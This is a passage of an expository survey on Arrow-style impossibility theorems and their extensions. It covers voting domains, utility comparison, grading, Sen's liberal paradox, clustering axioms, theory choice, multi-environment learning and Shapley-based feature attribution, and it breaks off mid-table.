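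In 2007 Fleurbaey recommended a weaker condition, under which the ranking of two options may also depend on which other options each person considers exactly as good as either of them. He credited the condition to earlier work by Bengt Hansson and Elisha Pazner, and described rules that satisfy it and Arrow's other conditions. To apply these rules, a planner must learn how people feel about many divisions that nobody has proposed.

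### Excluding some combinations of preferences

Black kept majority voting but restricted the preference profiles to which it applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his result with three bears who must agree on the temperature of their porridge.

| Bear | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papa | hot | warm | cold |
| Mama | cold | warm | hot |
| Baby | warm | hot | cold |

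Warm beats hot because Mama and Baby prefer it. Warm and hot both beat cold because Papa and Baby prefer them to cold, so the social ranking is warm, hot, cold. These preferences are single-peaked, because each bear likes porridge less the further its temperature is from the bear's favourite.

Black proved that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always produces a ranking. The median voter's favourite comes first, with as many other voters' favourites on one side of it as on the other. Here the median voter is Baby. If someone proposes a colder option than the median voter's favourite, the median voter and everyone who likes hotter porridge will oppose it, and together they are a majority. The same argument applies to hotter options. Condorcet's cycle cannot occur, because voters with single-peaked preferences never rank the middle of three options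 last, and in Condorcet's profile each option is last on somebody's ballot.

With an even number of voters, majority rule can fail to produce a ranking from single-peaked preferences. Two people with the ballots C, A, B and B, C, A have single-peaked preferences along the line B, C, A. By majority, A ties with B and B ties with C, but both people prefer C to A. Hervé Moulin suggested in 1980 adding a phantom voter whose ballot is fixed in advance. If that ballot is C, B, A, the majority ranking is also C, B, A. Moulin used such phantoms to describe a class of rules that voters cannot manipulate. Dasgupta and Maskin found that on any domain without Condorcet cycles, an extension of majority rule is immune to manipulation and satisfies independence, the Pareto requirement and equal treatment of voters and candidates.

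All this depends on voters having suitable preferences, which is more likely when everyone judges the options by one thing, such as their cost or their position between left and right. The political theorist David Miller suggested in 1992 that discussion could make people's preferences single-peaked, and Christian List and John Dryzek argued in 2003 that even a partial move in that direction would make democratic decisions easier. List and co-authors presented evidence in 2013 that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to being single-peaked. But someone who must choose a rule before the discussion can't rely on this happening.

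The remedy usually fails when the options differ in more than one respect. In Sen's example, people who care only about their own share divide a cake. Suppose three of them have twelve slices to divide.

| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Persons 2 and 3 vote for division 2 over division 1, persons 1 and 3 for division 3 over division 2, and persons 1 and 2 for division 1 over division 3. Every other division can also be outvoted, because someone always has at least four slices, and the other two can vote to take two of them and keep one each.

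A division into three shares takes two numbers to describe, since the third share is whatever remains, so the options fill part of a plane rather than a line. A vote on how much to spend on schools and how much on roads also has two dimensions. Plott studied choices of this type in 1967, with voters who like an option less the further it is from their favourite point. He found that a policy can withstand every majority challenge only if the voters' favourites balance one another in opposite directions around it. A small change in one person's opinion can destroy this balance. Richard McKelvey showed in the 1970s that without such a policy, a series of majority votes can generally lead from any policy to any other, so whoever controls the agenda could obtain almost any result.

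In 1969, Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik worked out exactly which restrictions on preferences keep majority decisions free of cycles. Their conditions are much less strict than the earlier ones, but Sen thinks many real situations would still violate them. Voters may well agree about a government that has failed to prevent a famine, but questions about who gets what are the most likely to produce cycles. Welfare economics consists largely of such questions.

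### Asking people for more than a ranking

Arrow had excluded the strength of preferences, and in 1970 Sen examined what would happen if each person could report a number, or utility, for every option. The numbers do not remove the impossibility unless they can be compared between people.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Y | 0 | 6 | 6 |

X has the higher total. But if there is no common unit, the unit of person 2's scale is as arbitrary as the choice between feet and inches, so doubling every number on it doesn't change what the numbers mean. After doubling, Y has the higher total, by 12 to 10. A rule that must give the same result before and after the doubling therefore cannot use totals.

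The same reasoning shows that Arrow's theorem still applies. By independence, the comparison of X and Y may use only each person's numbers for those two options. Changing the unit and zero point of a person's scale can always turn these numbers into 1 for the preferred option and 0 for the other. This leaves only the information on an ordinary ballot, which is who prefers which option.

Even rough comparisons between people provide an escape from the theorem. Suppose an observer can tell who is worse off than whom, but not by how much. A rule can then rank the options by how well the worst-off person does under each, which is the idea behind the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle. This rule always produces a ranking, and no one person's preference always prevails. It also satisfies weak Pareto, because if everyone gains, so does whoever is worst off. Adding up utilities requires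 the observer to compare people's gains and losses, but Sen points out that these comparisons need not be exact. Anybody can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, without a precise scale for happiness.

In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins helped persuade economists that comparisons of well-being between people have no scientific basis, because "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Sen rejects this, but what to compare is a harder question. He distrusts reports of satisfaction because people adjust to hardship. In a survey of Bengal in 1944, after the famine, widows hardly ever described their health as indifferent, while widowers complained about theirs a great deal. Sen would rather compare what people are able to do with their lives, using evidence such as illness, nutrition and literacy.

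Voters can also give grades, such as "good" or "poor", which are ordered but need not measure anything. Here three voters with the same preference orders as in Condorcet's cycle grade three candidates.

| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | excellent | good | poor |
| 2 | poor | excellent | acceptable |
| 3 | acceptable | poor | good |
| Median grade | acceptable | good | acceptable |

The median is the middle grade of the three. Ranking the candidates by median grade puts B first and ties A and C for second. The ranking cannot contain a cycle because the grades are ordered, and the comparison of two candidates depends only on their own grades. With an odd number of voters, this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki pointed out this way around Arrow's theorem in 2007 and developed a more refined version, majority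 judgment. Arrow came to agree late in his life, and said in 2012 that this way of voting "is not included in my theorem".

Median grades can overrule a majority. Voters 1 and 3 both prefer A to B, yet B finishes ahead of A, and would do so even without C in the race. Maskin objects that when there are only two candidates, voting on utilities or grades encourages people to exaggerate, while ordinary majority voting gives them no reason to lie. If A and B were the only candidates here, voter 1 could make A win by grading B as poor. Maskin adds that offering someone a choice between two options can check a ranking, but there is no similar test for the strength of a preference.

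The method also relies on the words meaning the same thing to everyone. If voter 1 were a stricter judge and called B acceptable, all three candidates would tie, even though her opinion of them had not changed. Balinski and Laraki therefore insist that voters need a common language of grades. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if voters may have very different thresholds for each grade, their grades contain no more information than rankings, and an impossibility much like Arrow's returns. Numbers failed in Sen's theorem for the same reason, because one person's mark was not comparable with another's.

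### When liberty conflicts with unanimity

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved a different kind of impossibility. Any rule that works for all preferences, satisfies the Pareto requirement, and respects a minimum of personal liberty will sometimes produce a cycle. A minimum of personal liberty means that at least two people each have some private matter on which their own preference determines the social preference.

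Sen's example concerns a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, whom Econlib calls Mr. Prude and Mr. Lewd.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, and that choice is his own business, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Lewd would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, and that choice is his own business, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". Both men would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so "Prude" ranks above "Lewd", which completes the cycle.

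The argument uses one profile and does not assume independence, so neither Borda's rule nor Maskin's condition avoids the impossibility. Sen argues in his Nobel lecture that comparing utilities between people does not help either. Prude's right to decide what he reads does not depend on how strongly Lewd feels about it, and a unanimous preference is unanimous however weak it is. The conflict would not arise if each man cared only about his own reading, but unrestricted domain includes people who care what others do.

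Critics such as Robert Sugden have objected that liberty means control over one's own decisions, whatever the outcome. Sen accepts that this is part of liberty but doubts that it removes the conflict between liberty and unanimity. In his view, each must give way in some cases, and people's political values can help decide which one should. For example, Lewd might want Prude to read the book and still believe that the decision should be Prude's.

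### Rules that people can use

Clubs, other organisations and some political elections use Borda's rule. Majority voting works well for an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences, and voters who share a language of grades can use the median grade. Allowing intransitive ties has not produced a comparable method, because the resulting rules give somebody a veto over every decision.

Sen considers voting natural for elections and committees but unsuitable for judging how well a society is doing, because the interests of people who do not vote would have no direct influence and ballots do not show who is better off than whom. For such judgments, the most productive response to the theorem was to use more information. The United Nations' annual Human Development Reports, for instance, compare countries by observed features of people's living conditions.

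Poverty measurement is an example of what economists gained. The traditional method counts the people whose income is below a poverty line. Suppose the line is 100 euros a week, and two towns of equal size each have two poor residents. In one town they both live on 90 euros, and in the other on 20. The count is two in each town, although poverty is clearly worse in the second. In 1976 Sen proposed axioms that make a measure depend on how far people fall below the line and on how the shortfall is distributed among them. These axioms do not lead to an impossibility, because incomes can be compared between people, unlike the preferences on Arrow's ballots.

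Economists have since derived several such measures, and Sen came to prefer Anthony Shorrocks's variation to his own. Sen calls the result an "embarrassment of riches", in which theorists need further axioms to choose among the measures that work. James Foster has argued for one such axiom, which requires that a country's poverty can be broken down into the poverty of its regions or other groups, and Sen has argued against it.

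## 2002 to 2022: Arrow-style theorems in clustering, theory choice and machine learning

Arrow's proof does not depend on the rankings coming from people, so the theorem might apply wherever several rankings must be combined into one. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried applying it to choosing between scientific theories and to machine learning. Others borrowed only Arrow's method of listing desirable properties and working out whether anything can have them all. One well-known result of that method concerns clustering, the task of dividing data into groups of similar items.

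### Grouping points by distance

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered methods that take the distance between every two points in a set and return one way of dividing the set into groups. He proposed three axioms:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the groups, so it makes no difference whether someone measures in miles or kilometres.
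- Richness: for every possible grouping, there are some distances for which the method returns it.
- Strengthening: if no two points in the same group move further apart, and no two points in different groups move closer together, the method still returns the same groups.

Kleinberg called the last axiom "consistency", but it has nothing to do with freedom from contradiction.

No method satisfies all three. By richness, some list of distances produces the grouping in which every point is alone. No two points share a group, so any increase in these distances counts as strengthening and must leave the result unchanged. Multiplying any other list of distances by a large enough number makes every distance exceed the corresponding one on the first list. The method must then leave every point alone, and by scale invariance it must do the same for the list before multiplication. It therefore returns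 the same grouping whatever the distances are, which violates richness.

The conflict arises whenever a method can return one grouping and also another that splits one of its groups, so it remains even if richness no longer requires that a method be able to isolate every point. Suppose a method sometimes divides four points into AB and CD, and sometimes into AB, C and D. Let A and B be extremely close together, C and D a moderate distance apart, and the two pairs very far from each other. With suitable distances, strengthening requires the answer AB and CD. If every distance is then multiplied by a large enough number, strengthening requires AB, C and D, but scale invariance requires the answer to stay the same.

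Kleinberg also showed that natural methods satisfy any two of the axioms. Take four towns on a straight road, at kilometres 0, 1, 3 and 5. The method known as single linkage starts with each town on its own and keeps joining the two nearest groups. Each of these stopping rules puts the first two towns together and leaves the others alone:

| Stop when | Axiom that fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| three groups are left | richness | it can never return two groups |
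| the next gap is over 1.5 km | scale invariance | on a road ten times as long, every town would be alone |
| the next gap is over 30% of the longest distance | strengthening | if the last town moves to kilometre 100, the limit rises to 30 km and the third town joins the first two |

In *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), Ackerman and Ben-David argued that the impossibility is largely "an artifact of the specific formalism". Moving the last town to kilometre 100 greatly strengthens the case for two groups, with the first three towns together and the last one alone, without weakening the case for three. Kleinberg's axiom prevents a method from taking this into account.

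Ackerman and Ben-David therefore stated the axioms for measures that give every grouping a score. One of their measures is the longest single gap that must be crossed to move between points within a group, divided by the shortest distance between groups. Lower scores are better.

| Grouping | Last town at km 5 | Last town at km 100 |
|---|---|---|
| first two together, others alone | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
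| first three together, last alone | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 2 ÷ 97 ≈ 0.02 |

In the new version, strengthening must not worsen the score of the grouping it favours. The three groups keep their score of 0.5, so the measure complies, even though another grouping now scores better. Richness now means that every grouping, except the two trivial ones that isolate every point or put all the points together, has the best score for some distances. The measure satisfies this too, and it is scale invariant because it is a ratio. Ackerman and Ben-David added a fourth axiom, that the identity of individual points must not matter, because the other three permit a measure that doubles the score whenever two particular points are in different groups.

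Anyone who needs one grouping will presumably pick the one with the best score. That procedure is a clustering method of Kleinberg's type, so it must violate one of his axioms, and the example of the towns shows that it violates strengthening. Scores therefore leave the conflict in place, but they make the violation easy to accept. Strengthening reasonably requires that evidence for a grouping not count against it, but it also requires that the same evidence never help another grouping more, and there is little reason to want that. *Clustering Redemption* (2018) finds the same fault in the axiom, on the grounds that when one of several groups splits in two, it seems more natural to count one more group.

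The conflict disappears when methods return a hierarchy, with small groups nested inside larger ones. When the last town moves away, a hierarchy can keep the first two towns as a group and add a larger group that includes the third. In *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) adapted Kleinberg's axioms to hierarchies and found infinitely many methods that satisfy them, including a version of single linkage that can join more than two groups at once. Similar versions of other standard methods, such as average linkage, do not satisfy the axioms.

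The successful methods all recognise groups that are far enough apart, but they can disagree about other groups. A user who has to put every customer in exactly one category must still choose a level of the hierarchy. If a hierarchy or a set of scores is enough for the task, the conflict between the axioms came from the formalisation. If the task requires a single grouping, the conflict remains, and strengthening is the obvious axiom to give up.

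### Criteria in place of voters

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that no single algorithm is the right way to weigh these criteria. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treated the criteria as voters, since each one ranks the theories. The mathematician Kenneth May had used the same idea in 1954 to explain why one person's preferences can form a cycle. Kuhn thought there were many acceptable algorithms, but if Arrow's conditions apply to theory choice, there are none for three or more theories.

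Okasha found all the conditions reasonable. A theory that does better on every criterion should come out ahead, the comparison of two theories should not depend on how a third one does, and a rule should be able to handle any combination of rankings. Non-dictatorship was the most debatable, because a strict empiricist might want fit with the data to settle every comparison, with simplicity only breaking ties. But real data contain noise, and a theory that fits every measurement exactly has fitted the noise as well.

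Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, rejected this last condition because a criterion such as simplicity can rank the same theories in only one way, whereas a voter can change her mind about the candidates. If Copernicus's astronomy was easier to compute with than Ptolemy's, no discovery could have reversed that ranking. Similarly, a statistical model with three adjustable parameters is simpler than one with five, whatever the data. Rankings by fit can vary, because the measurements could have favoured either theory. Susan Hurley had already argued in 1985 that moral values, unlike people, can rank given options in only one way.

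In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) accepted that the unrestricted domain condition is inappropriate for theory choice, but not that dropping it removes the impossibility. Arrow's proof does not need every profile, and economists have found many smaller domains on which the other conditions still contradict one another. Okasha asked whether this happens with just two criteria, a fixed ranking by simplicity and a ranking by fit that can be any ordering. The economist John Weymark worked out the case without ties and found that some rules satisfy the other conditions.

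One such rule puts the simplest theory first and ranks the rest by fit. Neither criterion is a dictator, because fit doesn't affect which theory comes first and simplicity doesn't affect the order of the rest. But hardly anyone would use this rule, since the simplest theory comes first however badly it fits. Weymark also proved that among any three theories, one criterion alone determines the ranking of at least one pair. This is because simplicity always ranks a given pair the same way, so independence requires the same result every time fit ranks that pair the opposite way. A large gain in fit therefore cannot outweigh simplicity unless a small gain does too.

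Morreau acknowledged the further difficulty that some theorems related to Arrow's hold even if the rankings do not vary, provided that the options are diverse enough. Robert Parks proved one in 1976, and Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng proved another. These theorems replace independence with a neutrality condition, which compares different pairs of options within one profile. If every voter ranks x against y as they rank z against w, the collective ranking must also order the two pairs the same way.

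Suppose theory A has one more parameter than theory B and makes 1% less error, while theory C has one more parameter than theory D and makes half as much error. Fit favours A over B and C over D, while simplicity favours B and D. Neutrality therefore does not allow a scientist to prefer C to D but B to A, though a scientist could sensibly do so because C's gain in fit is much larger than A's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses neutrality in welfare economics for a similar reason, that it excludes relevant information.

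Okasha favours avoiding the impossibility by using that information, as Sen did with utilities. A Bayesian, for example, multiplies a theory's prior probability (how likely it seemed before the evidence) by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true.

| Theory | Prior probability | Probability of the evidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
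| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Theory 2 has the highest product, though it scores highest on neither criterion. Doubling every number in one column would double all the products and leave their order unchanged, so the two criteria do not need a common unit, but each needs a zero that is not arbitrary. With such zeros, it is meaningful to say that one theory gains a larger percentage on one criterion than it loses on the other. Even that comparison was impossible when Sen's two people had scales with arbitrary zeros.

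In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, a reply to Okasha's paper of the same main title, Stegenga doubted that scientists often have such measurements. Okasha agreed that simplicity sometimes allows only a ranking of theories. For such cases, *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes grades that mean the same for every criterion. Boyer-Kassem (2026) also uses grades in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*.

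Stegenga argued in 2013 that Arrow's theorem limits how scientists can combine different kinds of evidence. Eleonora Cresto and Diego Tajer replied in 2020 by restricting the domain. They relied on confirmational holism, the view that evidence tests a hypothesis only together with many background assumptions. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem, because a failed prediction does not show which assumption was wrong. Cresto and Tajer argue that holism also makes it possible to combine evidence, because it excludes some of the combinations that Stegenga's argument needs. Their restriction comes from how the pieces of evidence depend on one another, whereas Morreau's comes from a criterion that cannot vary.

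### Learning from several sources

Hospitals in different countries produce different data, and a diagnostic model that works well in one may fail in another. Muandet (2022), in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, asked whether a learning algorithm can make proper use of data from several such environments. Every candidate model has a risk in each environment, usually its average error there. The algorithm receives the risks and picks a model. Muandet's conditions correspond closely to Arrow's:

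| Arrow | Muandet |
|---|---|
| voters | environments |
| options | candidate models |
| unrestricted domain | the algorithm must handle any risks |
| social ordering | choices from larger and smaller sets of models must fit together |
| weak Pareto | if one model has a lower risk everywhere, choose it over the other |
| independence | the choice depends only on how environments rank the available models |
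| non-dictatorship ("collective intelligence") | no environment always gets its way |
| ballots contain only rankings | rescaling one environment's risks must not change the choice |

No algorithm meets all these conditions. Dropping non-dictatorship leaves only algorithms that minimise the risk in one environment and ignore the others. Muandet states the theorem for three or more environments, but Arrow's argument needs three options and only two voters, so it also covers two environments.

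The rescaling condition has no counterpart among Arrow's five, because his ballots contain no numbers to rescale. Suppose three hospitals count wrong diagnoses per 100 patients.

| Hospital | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 30 | 12 |
| Total | 50 | 36 |

Model G has the lower total. Dividing hospital 3's figures by ten would give F the lower total, 23 against 25.2, so choosing the lowest total violates the condition. But if a wrong diagnosis is as harmful in hospital 3 as in the others, there is no reason to allow the division. Federated learning, in which phones or hospitals help train a shared model while keeping their own data, usually minimises a weighted sum of this kind. The theorem shows that such methods depend on comparing errors between environments, but not that they fail.

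Muandet regards these comparisons as the main obstacle and calls the problem "informational incomparability". He asks whether a new system for diagnosing COVID-19 would bring the same improvement to a hospital in Baltimore as to one in Thailand. If nobody can tell, only the rankings are usable. Privacy law may prevent hospitals from sharing the information needed to compare improvements, and errors on images and text may have no common unit.

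Muandet suggests relaxing the rescaling condition where comparisons are possible, but this is not enough, because his independence condition, as he writes it, already limits the algorithm to rankings. To use totals, a designer must also loosen independence, as Sen did, so that the choice can depend on the sizes of the risks.

Muandet also considers dropping the requirement that choices fit together, but this would make it very hard to select among models. Another option, restricting the domain, is already common because researchers often assume that some structure, such as a causal relationship, is the same in every environment. He calls this "domain restriction in disguise" and warns that it is hard to test in practice. An environment's ranking of models is less fixed than a ranking by simplicity, since new patients could reverse a hospital's ranking of two models.

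The experiments Muandet cites as evidence for the theorem do not support it. In these experiments, special methods for learning from several environments did no better than standard training. But standard training there pooled the data from all the environments, whereas the theorem allows only algorithms that learn from a single environment.

### Checks before applying the theorem

To apply Arrow's theorem to a new problem, a theorist has to find something that plays the part of the voters. Clustering has no such thing, because the input is a single list of distances, so Kleinberg needed a separate proof. The criteria in theory choice and the environments in machine learning are better candidates, because each criterion or environment ranks the options.

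The next question is whether those rankings can vary freely. Okasha's reply to Morreau showed that ruling out some combinations of rankings is not enough to escape the theorem. Someone must also find a rule that works on the remaining combinations, and it should be one that people would want to use.

A further condition must make the results for different inputs agree in some way. Independence does this for profiles, and strengthening does it for lists of distances. A scientist choosing once, among theories and data she already has, may see no need for such a condition. She would then need to consider only theorems that compare pairs within one profile, and could ask whether neutrality is reasonable for her theories.

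Suppose the bank wants to use the same principle every year to choose among three scoring models, and each branch ranks the models by the losses from bad loans. The branches are the voters, and a year with different customers could reverse any of their rankings. If the bank had only the rankings, Arrow's theorem would be an obstacle. But every branch measures its losses in euros, so the bank can add them up.

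## 1953 to 2022: the Shapley axioms and their use in explaining models

Three years after Arrow published his impossibility theorem, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved the opposite kind of result. He listed axioms for dividing what a group earns together and showed that exactly one method satisfies them. The researchers who brought axioms into interpretability took them from Shapley's problem rather than Arrow's, so they began with a characterisation result that seemed to determine which method to use.

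Shapley's theorem concerns cooperative games. A game v gives a number v(S) for every group S of players, the amount that the group could earn without the others, and v is 0 for the empty group. A method φ then gives each player i a share φᵢ(v). If N is the group of all n players, the axioms are:

- Completeness: the shares add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: if i and j would add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them, their shares are equal.
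- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets 0.
- Additivity: when two games with the same players are added together, each player's share is the sum of her shares in the two games.

The only method that satisfies all four is the Shapley value:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S without player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. If the players arrive one at a time in a random order, the first bracket is the probability that the players who arrive before i are exactly those in S. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount a player adds on arrival, over all possible orders.

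Suppose a bank's model gives 10 points for a permanent job, 20 for savings, and another 20 for having both. An applicant with both scores 50 points more than the baseline, an applicant with neither.

| Order | Job adds | Savings add |
|---|---|---|
| job first | 10 | 40 |
| savings first | 30 | 20 |
| average | 20 | 30 |

The extra 20 points come from an interaction between the features, and the order decides which feature gets them. Averaging gives half to each.

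### Why only one method fits

The proof of uniqueness splits a game into simple parts, called unanimity games. In such a game, a group earns a fixed amount if it includes every member of a particular team T, and otherwise earns nothing. The bank's example has three parts, and the axioms determine the shares in each.

| Part | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points for a job | 10 | 0 |
| 20 points for savings | 0 | 20 |
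| 20 points for both | 10 | 10 |
| Sum | 20 | 30 |

In a unanimity game, anyone outside the team is a null player and gets 0. The team's members are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by completeness these shares add up to the amount the team earns. Every game is a sum of unanimity games, some of them with negative amounts. The amount for a single player is what that player earns alone, and the amount for each larger team T is v(T) minus the amounts for all the smaller teams inside it. Additivity then fixes every player's share in the whole game. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a version of this proof based on a 1975 paper by Pradeep Dubey.

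The formula satisfies the axioms. In any order of arrival, the players' contributions sum to v(N), and a null player contributes nothing. Averaging over all orders treats all players alike and preserves sums of games.

Additivity plays much the same role here as independence does in Arrow's proof, and Little's objection applies to it as it does to linearity. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) questions the axiom with a model that multiplies its features together. The features are independent with mean zero. If any feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, so the game is a unanimity game for the team of all features. With feature values of 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each feature gets 20/3, even though raising the first feature by one would double the output and raising the third by one would increase it by only a tenth.

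### Features as players

In 2009, Erik Štrumbelj, Igor Kononenko and a colleague proposed using Shapley values to explain a model's prediction by retraining the model on every subset of its features. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, needs only the original model. The features are the players, and v(S) is the model's average output for inputs that have the same values for the features in S as the input being explained, minus its average output overall. For a loan applicant, v(income) would be the average score of people with the same income, minus the average score of everyone.

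A model with 20 features has more than a million possible groups of features. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear regression gives the same numbers as Shapley's formula, so a program can estimate those numbers from a sample of groups.

Lundberg and Lee presented SHAP as the result of a theorem. H. Peyton Young had proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies completeness, symmetry and a monotonicity axiom, which says that if a player adds at least as much to every group in one game as in another, her share must be at least as large in the first game. Lundberg and Lee applied this result to explanations and asserted that symmetry was redundant. They concluded that there is "only one possible additive feature attribution method" with the properties they wanted, and that methods not based on Shapley values must violate completeness or monotonicity. The methods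 they had in mind included LIME and DeepLIFT, two popular ways of explaining predictions.

Symmetry has to be assumed separately, because a method can satisfy completeness and monotonicity and still treat identical features differently. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that a method can do this by adding the features in one fixed order and crediting each with the change it makes. In the bank's example, such a method gives the job 10 points and savings 40. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, proves the point with two features that are each worth 1 alone and 3 together. A fixed order gives 1 to the feature added first and 2 to the other, while the Shapley value gives each 1.5.

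Van Batenburg also found that adding symmetry back, in the form Lundberg and Lee's wording suggests, produces a contradiction. Suppose an input has one feature and lacks another that would have contributed just as much. The missing feature must get an attribution of 0, so by symmetry the other must get 0 too, and the attributions cannot add up to the output. He repaired the theorem by applying symmetry and monotonicity only to features the input has.

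### A straight path from the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms in 2017 because they could not find a satisfactory experiment for evaluating attribution methods. A common test changes the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how far the model's score drops. But the changed picture may be unlike any in the training data, so a surprising result could come from the picture, the model or the method.

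Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, changing all the features at once. Along the way it records the slope of the output F with respect to each feature:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The integral is the average slope along the line, and the first factor is the total change in the feature. In the bank's example, let a and b measure the job and the savings on a scale from 0 to 1, with F = 10a + 20b + 20ab. On the line, a and b both equal t. The slope for the job is 10 + 20t, which averages 20, and the slope for savings is 20 + 20t, which averages 30.

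Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. A tiny step along the line changes F by the sum, over all features, of F's slope in that feature times the change in the feature. Adding up the steps shows that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). The same argument works for any other reasonably smooth path from the baseline to the input, so each such path gives a complete method.

To justify the straight line, Sundararajan and colleagues first cited a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman to show that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, a null-player axiom for features, and the requirement that two models with identical outputs get identical attributions. They then claimed, wrongly, that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. They acknowledged that averaging over several paths allows other methods, including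 one that the economists Shapley and Martin Shubik had used to share costs. This method applies the Shapley value to the game in which absent features take their baseline values. It changes one feature at a time, in every possible order, and a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features to order. Integrated gradients needs only 20 to 300 evaluations of the slopes.

The two methods agree on the bank's example but not in general. Sundararajan and Najmi compare them on the cube of the sum of two features, with values of 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero. The output is 216. Integrated gradients gives the features 180 and 36, while the Shapley–Shubik method gives them 170 and 46. Both methods satisfy Shapley's four axioms, and so does any weighted average of the two, such as 175 and 41. These axioms therefore no longer determine a single method when features vary continuously.

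Economists had found further axioms that separate the two methods. Proportionality requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the features' values, as when features of 5 and 1 receive attributions of 180 and 36. Demand monotonicity requires that if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising the feature never lowers its attribution. If the list of axioms also includes a technical one, that a feature's units and zero point must not affect its attribution, then adding proportionality leaves only the rule behind integrated gradients, and adding demand monotonicity leaves only the Shapley–Shubik method. In cost sharing, where these theorems hold, adding both is an example of the brinkmanship that Sen described, since it leaves no method because the Shapley–Shubik method violates proportionality.

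### One theorem, many Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee's theorem also holds only for a given way of representing absent features. A bank's model cannot score an applicant with no income entry, so someone must decide what v(S) means when part of the input is missing. Sundararajan and Najmi showed how much depends on this decision, using an example with two features, x and y. The model outputs the square of y, so x has no effect. In the data, x is almost always 1, and y is 1 or 2 equally often. The input to explain is an extremely rare case in which both features are 5.

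| What replaces an absent feature | x | y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| the average over similar cases, as in SHAP's definition | 11.25 | 11.25 | 22.5 |
| values from cases drawn at random | 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| values from one baseline, here x = 1 and y = 1 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

All three rows are Shapley values, and each satisfies Shapley's axioms for its own game. In the first row, x gets half the credit although the model never uses it. Only one case has x = 5, so knowing x is enough to predict the output of 25, which means x is not a null player in that game.

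Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features, trained on records of 442 patients. The model did not use seven of the features, yet SHAP's definition gave them credit. Exact measurements make the problem worse. If no two patients share any value, knowing any one feature identifies the patient, and all ten features get equal credit. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data had this effect, giving sex and body mass index identical attributions. Treating patients with similar values as matches reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on what counts as similar.

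They also reported that SHAP's definition violates linearity, but in their example the separate models have different features from the combined model. If x and y are players in every game, the attributions add up.

The other two rows have a different weakness. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) point out that replacing features separately creates impossible people, such as a husband who has never married. The model has never seen such a person, so its output for one may be meaningless. An overseer has to choose a row to suit her question. To find out whether the model uses ethnicity, she needs a method that gives no credit to unused features. If she suspects that the scores follow ethnicity through other features, such as a postcode, the first row is more useful because it gives credit to whatever predicts the output.

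Users may not know which version they have. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by averaging over similar cases, but they suggested simplifying the calculation by treating the features as independent, which amounts to using the second row. Sarpong and Commey still list the choice between these versions as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and ask researchers to report their choices along with the attributions.

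### A gap in the proofs for integrated gradients

Friedman's theorem is about sharing costs, where serving more demand never reduces the total cost and no one pays a negative share. But a model's output can fall when a feature rises, and attributions can be negative. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the theorem therefore does not carry over to models, and that the claim Sundararajan and colleagues based on it is false.

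Their counterexample is a path that doubles back. In the bank's example, such a path could add the job, add the savings, remove the job, remove the savings, and then add both again in the same order.

| Step | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|
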